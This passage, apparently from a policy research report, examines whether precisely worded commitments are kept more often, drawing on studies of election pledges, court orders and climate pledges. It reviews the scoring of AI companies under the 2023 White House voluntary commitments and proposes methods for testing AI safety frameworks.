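Research on election pledges has a much larger sample. Thomson, Royed and colleagues, in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), studied more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. They found that parties keep more of their promises than many voters assume, particularly parties that govern alone. But researchers in this field count a statement as a pledge only if they can establish whether the party carried it out. This makes the results more reliable but excludes the vaguest promises, so the study can't show whether those are kept less often.

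Governments don't write the court orders they have to obey, so they can't improve their compliance record by promising only what they already planned to do. Jeffrey Staton and Alexia Romero, in *Rational Remedies* (2019), studied orders in the Inter-American human rights system, where a court tells governments how to make up for violations. They found that governments were more likely to comply with clearer orders.

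However, the judges choose how clearly to write their orders. Staton and Georg Vanberg argued in *The Value of Vagueness* (2008) that judges sometimes write vaguely when they expect resistance, because open defiance of a clear order would embarrass the court. Vague orders would then be obeyed less often even if the vagueness didn't cause the disobedience. The same could happen with safety frameworks if lawyers insist on adding "where appropriate" to the promises they expect the company to struggle to keep.

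In their climate research, Bingler and colleagues compared each company's emissions with its cheap-talk index, the share of its commitments that are non-specific. Companies with a higher index tended to have faster-growing emissions. This is a better way to test wording than judging whether each company kept its word, because researchers can measure emissions the same way whether a company promised a lot or nothing.

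The result is only a correlation. Companies that already had plans to cut emissions would have found it easier to be specific, so specific commitments may reflect good intentions without strengthening them. Emissions are also a rough measure of whether a company followed its commitments, since it could keep every promise about packaging and business travel and still emit more as its factories grew.

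### The White House commitments of 2023

The closest study for AI is by Wang and colleagues, who scored the conduct of the 16 companies that signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company a 1 for every indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met, and a 0 for the rest. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent, and the average was just over half.

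Some of the commitments were much more exactly worded than others.

| Commitment | What the text asks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | "Robust mechanisms" that show which audio and images are AI-generated | 92% |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities, limits, safety evaluations and suitable uses | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Companies "commit generally to" safety research, privacy and protecting children | 55% |
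| Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external testing for a list of named risks | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support for research, education and public understanding | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Limited access and a programme to detect insider threats | 23% |

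Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The study's abstract gives 17 per cent for weight security instead of 23. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero.

The more exactly worded commitments did not clearly score higher. If the exact ones are public reporting, red-teaming, third-party reporting and the security of weights, they average 39 per cent, compared with 48 for the three loosest (societal risks, information sharing and society's challenges). Adding watermarking to the exact group raises its average to 50 per cent and reverses the result. But half of the companies don't make audio or image models and got most of their watermarking points for that reason. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent on watermarking.

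Individual indicators don't show a pattern either. Twelve companies got credit for the vague promise to advance AI safety research, while only two showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks. But no company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which is also vague, and all 16 got credit for the specific task of reporting what their models can do. Companies have a commercial reason to report this whether or not they have promised to.

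Even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret, because the scores depend on what companies chose to publish. Public reporting was the only commitment that required publication, so it is the only one for which a lack of published information counts as evidence of a breach. The precise commitments in this set are mostly about things outsiders can't easily see, so any effect of their wording is hard to separate from the effect of secrecy.

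The scorers also had to make the vague commitments more precise before scoring them. For "protect children", Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A stricter standard would have lowered the scores for vague promises even if the companies had acted no differently.

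Two scorers separately judged all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and they agreed on 76 per cent. If each gave credit about as often as in the final scores, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance alone, so Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.5. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments. A test of whether vague commitments are kept less often would therefore rely on scores that are uncertain partly because of that vagueness.

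Scores also depend on how the scorers split up the promises. The third-party reporting commitment let companies either set up a reward scheme or add AI to an existing one. The study scores these as two indicators, so a company that did one got half marks. If the two options count as one indicator, as under the Toronto rules for summit promises, doing either is enough. Eight of the 16 companies then kept the commitment, and the average score for it rises from 34 to 50 per cent.

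The commitments may not have applied to some of the companies scored. The version that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The study scored each company's main model at the end of 2024, whether or not it met those conditions. Some signatories, such as Palantir, mostly don't develop models.

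All 16 companies signed nearly the same text, so the differences between them can't show the effect of wording. They may instead reflect which companies signed first. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent, although both groups had over 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier companies' practices already fitted the commitments better.

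### How to test safety frameworks fairly

No published study seems to have linked scores for the wording of AI safety frameworks to what the developers did. Zhu scored the texts of frameworks, as did Stelling and colleagues. Wang and colleagues scored companies' conduct under the White House commitments, which had the same text for every company. Combining these results wouldn't show whether firmer wording is better kept, because the frameworks and the White House commitments contain different promises.

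A study would first have to decide how to treat vague promises. Suppose two developers make different promises, but each has outside experts test seven of its ten new models.

| Promise | Kept, read literally | Kept, if scorers read both as promising outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| "We will have outside experts test every model" | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| "We may invite outside experts where appropriate" | 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |

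If scorers read both promises literally, the developer with the looser promise looks more trustworthy. If they fill in the vague promise's missing details themselves, the two developers look equally reliable. If they leave the vague promise out as untestable, as researchers do with election pledges, they can't compare the two. The choice of scoring method therefore largely determines the result before anyone has looked at the effect of wording.

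A fair test would compare conduct directly, as the emissions study does, rather than judge whether each commitment was kept. Researchers could choose something that every developer either does or doesn't do, such as publishing safety test results by the day a model is released. They would first score each framework's wording on that subject. People who hadn't seen the frameworks would then record what each developer did at every major release, so that a firm promise couldn't influence their judgement. xAI's late model card for Grok 4 would be one observation.

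Researchers would then have to deal with selection, at least partly by comparing each developer with its own past. Here is an invented example:

| Developer | Results published on time, before the promise | After the promise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a firm promise | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Makes a loose promise | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

The developer with the firmer promise is 30 points ahead after the promises, but it was already 20 points ahead before them. The firmer wording could therefore have added at most 10 points, and even that assumes the two developers would otherwise have improved at the same rate. The developer might also have improved in preparation for its promise, as many countries did before accepting Article VIII. A study that started too late would include that improvement in the baseline and underestimate the effect of promising.

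Revisions offer another way to do this, because the wording changes while the company stays the same. For example, xAI changed "would" to "may" in its emergency steps, and Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Researchers could look for a change in conduct after such revisions, but they would have to be careful about the order of events, because a company that has already decided to behave differently may rewrite its framework to match.

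The effect of a promise's wording would be easiest to see when the promise is inconvenient to keep. Most developers publish test results when the results are good and there is plenty of time. A better test would be a release rushed out after a rival's, or one with embarrassing results. Such releases are rarer, and companies have more reason to hide what they did.

The small number of cases is a serious limit. Suppose 78 per cent of firm promises and 70 per cent of loose ones are kept, which is the likely gap for the 2025 G7 summit. Researchers would need about 470 promises of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with a standard test. For the 1996 gap, 78 against 60 per cent, they would need about 100 of each. Zhu's corpus of 710 instances is of little help, because for most of them no outsider knows whether the company kept its word.

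Studying one kind of public conduct across all developers' releases is therefore more realistic than studying whole frameworks. Such a study could show whether developers with firmer wording about publishing results publish them more often, but it couldn't show whether firmer wording about pausing development goes with pausing, since a developer might face that choice only once, in private, if at all.
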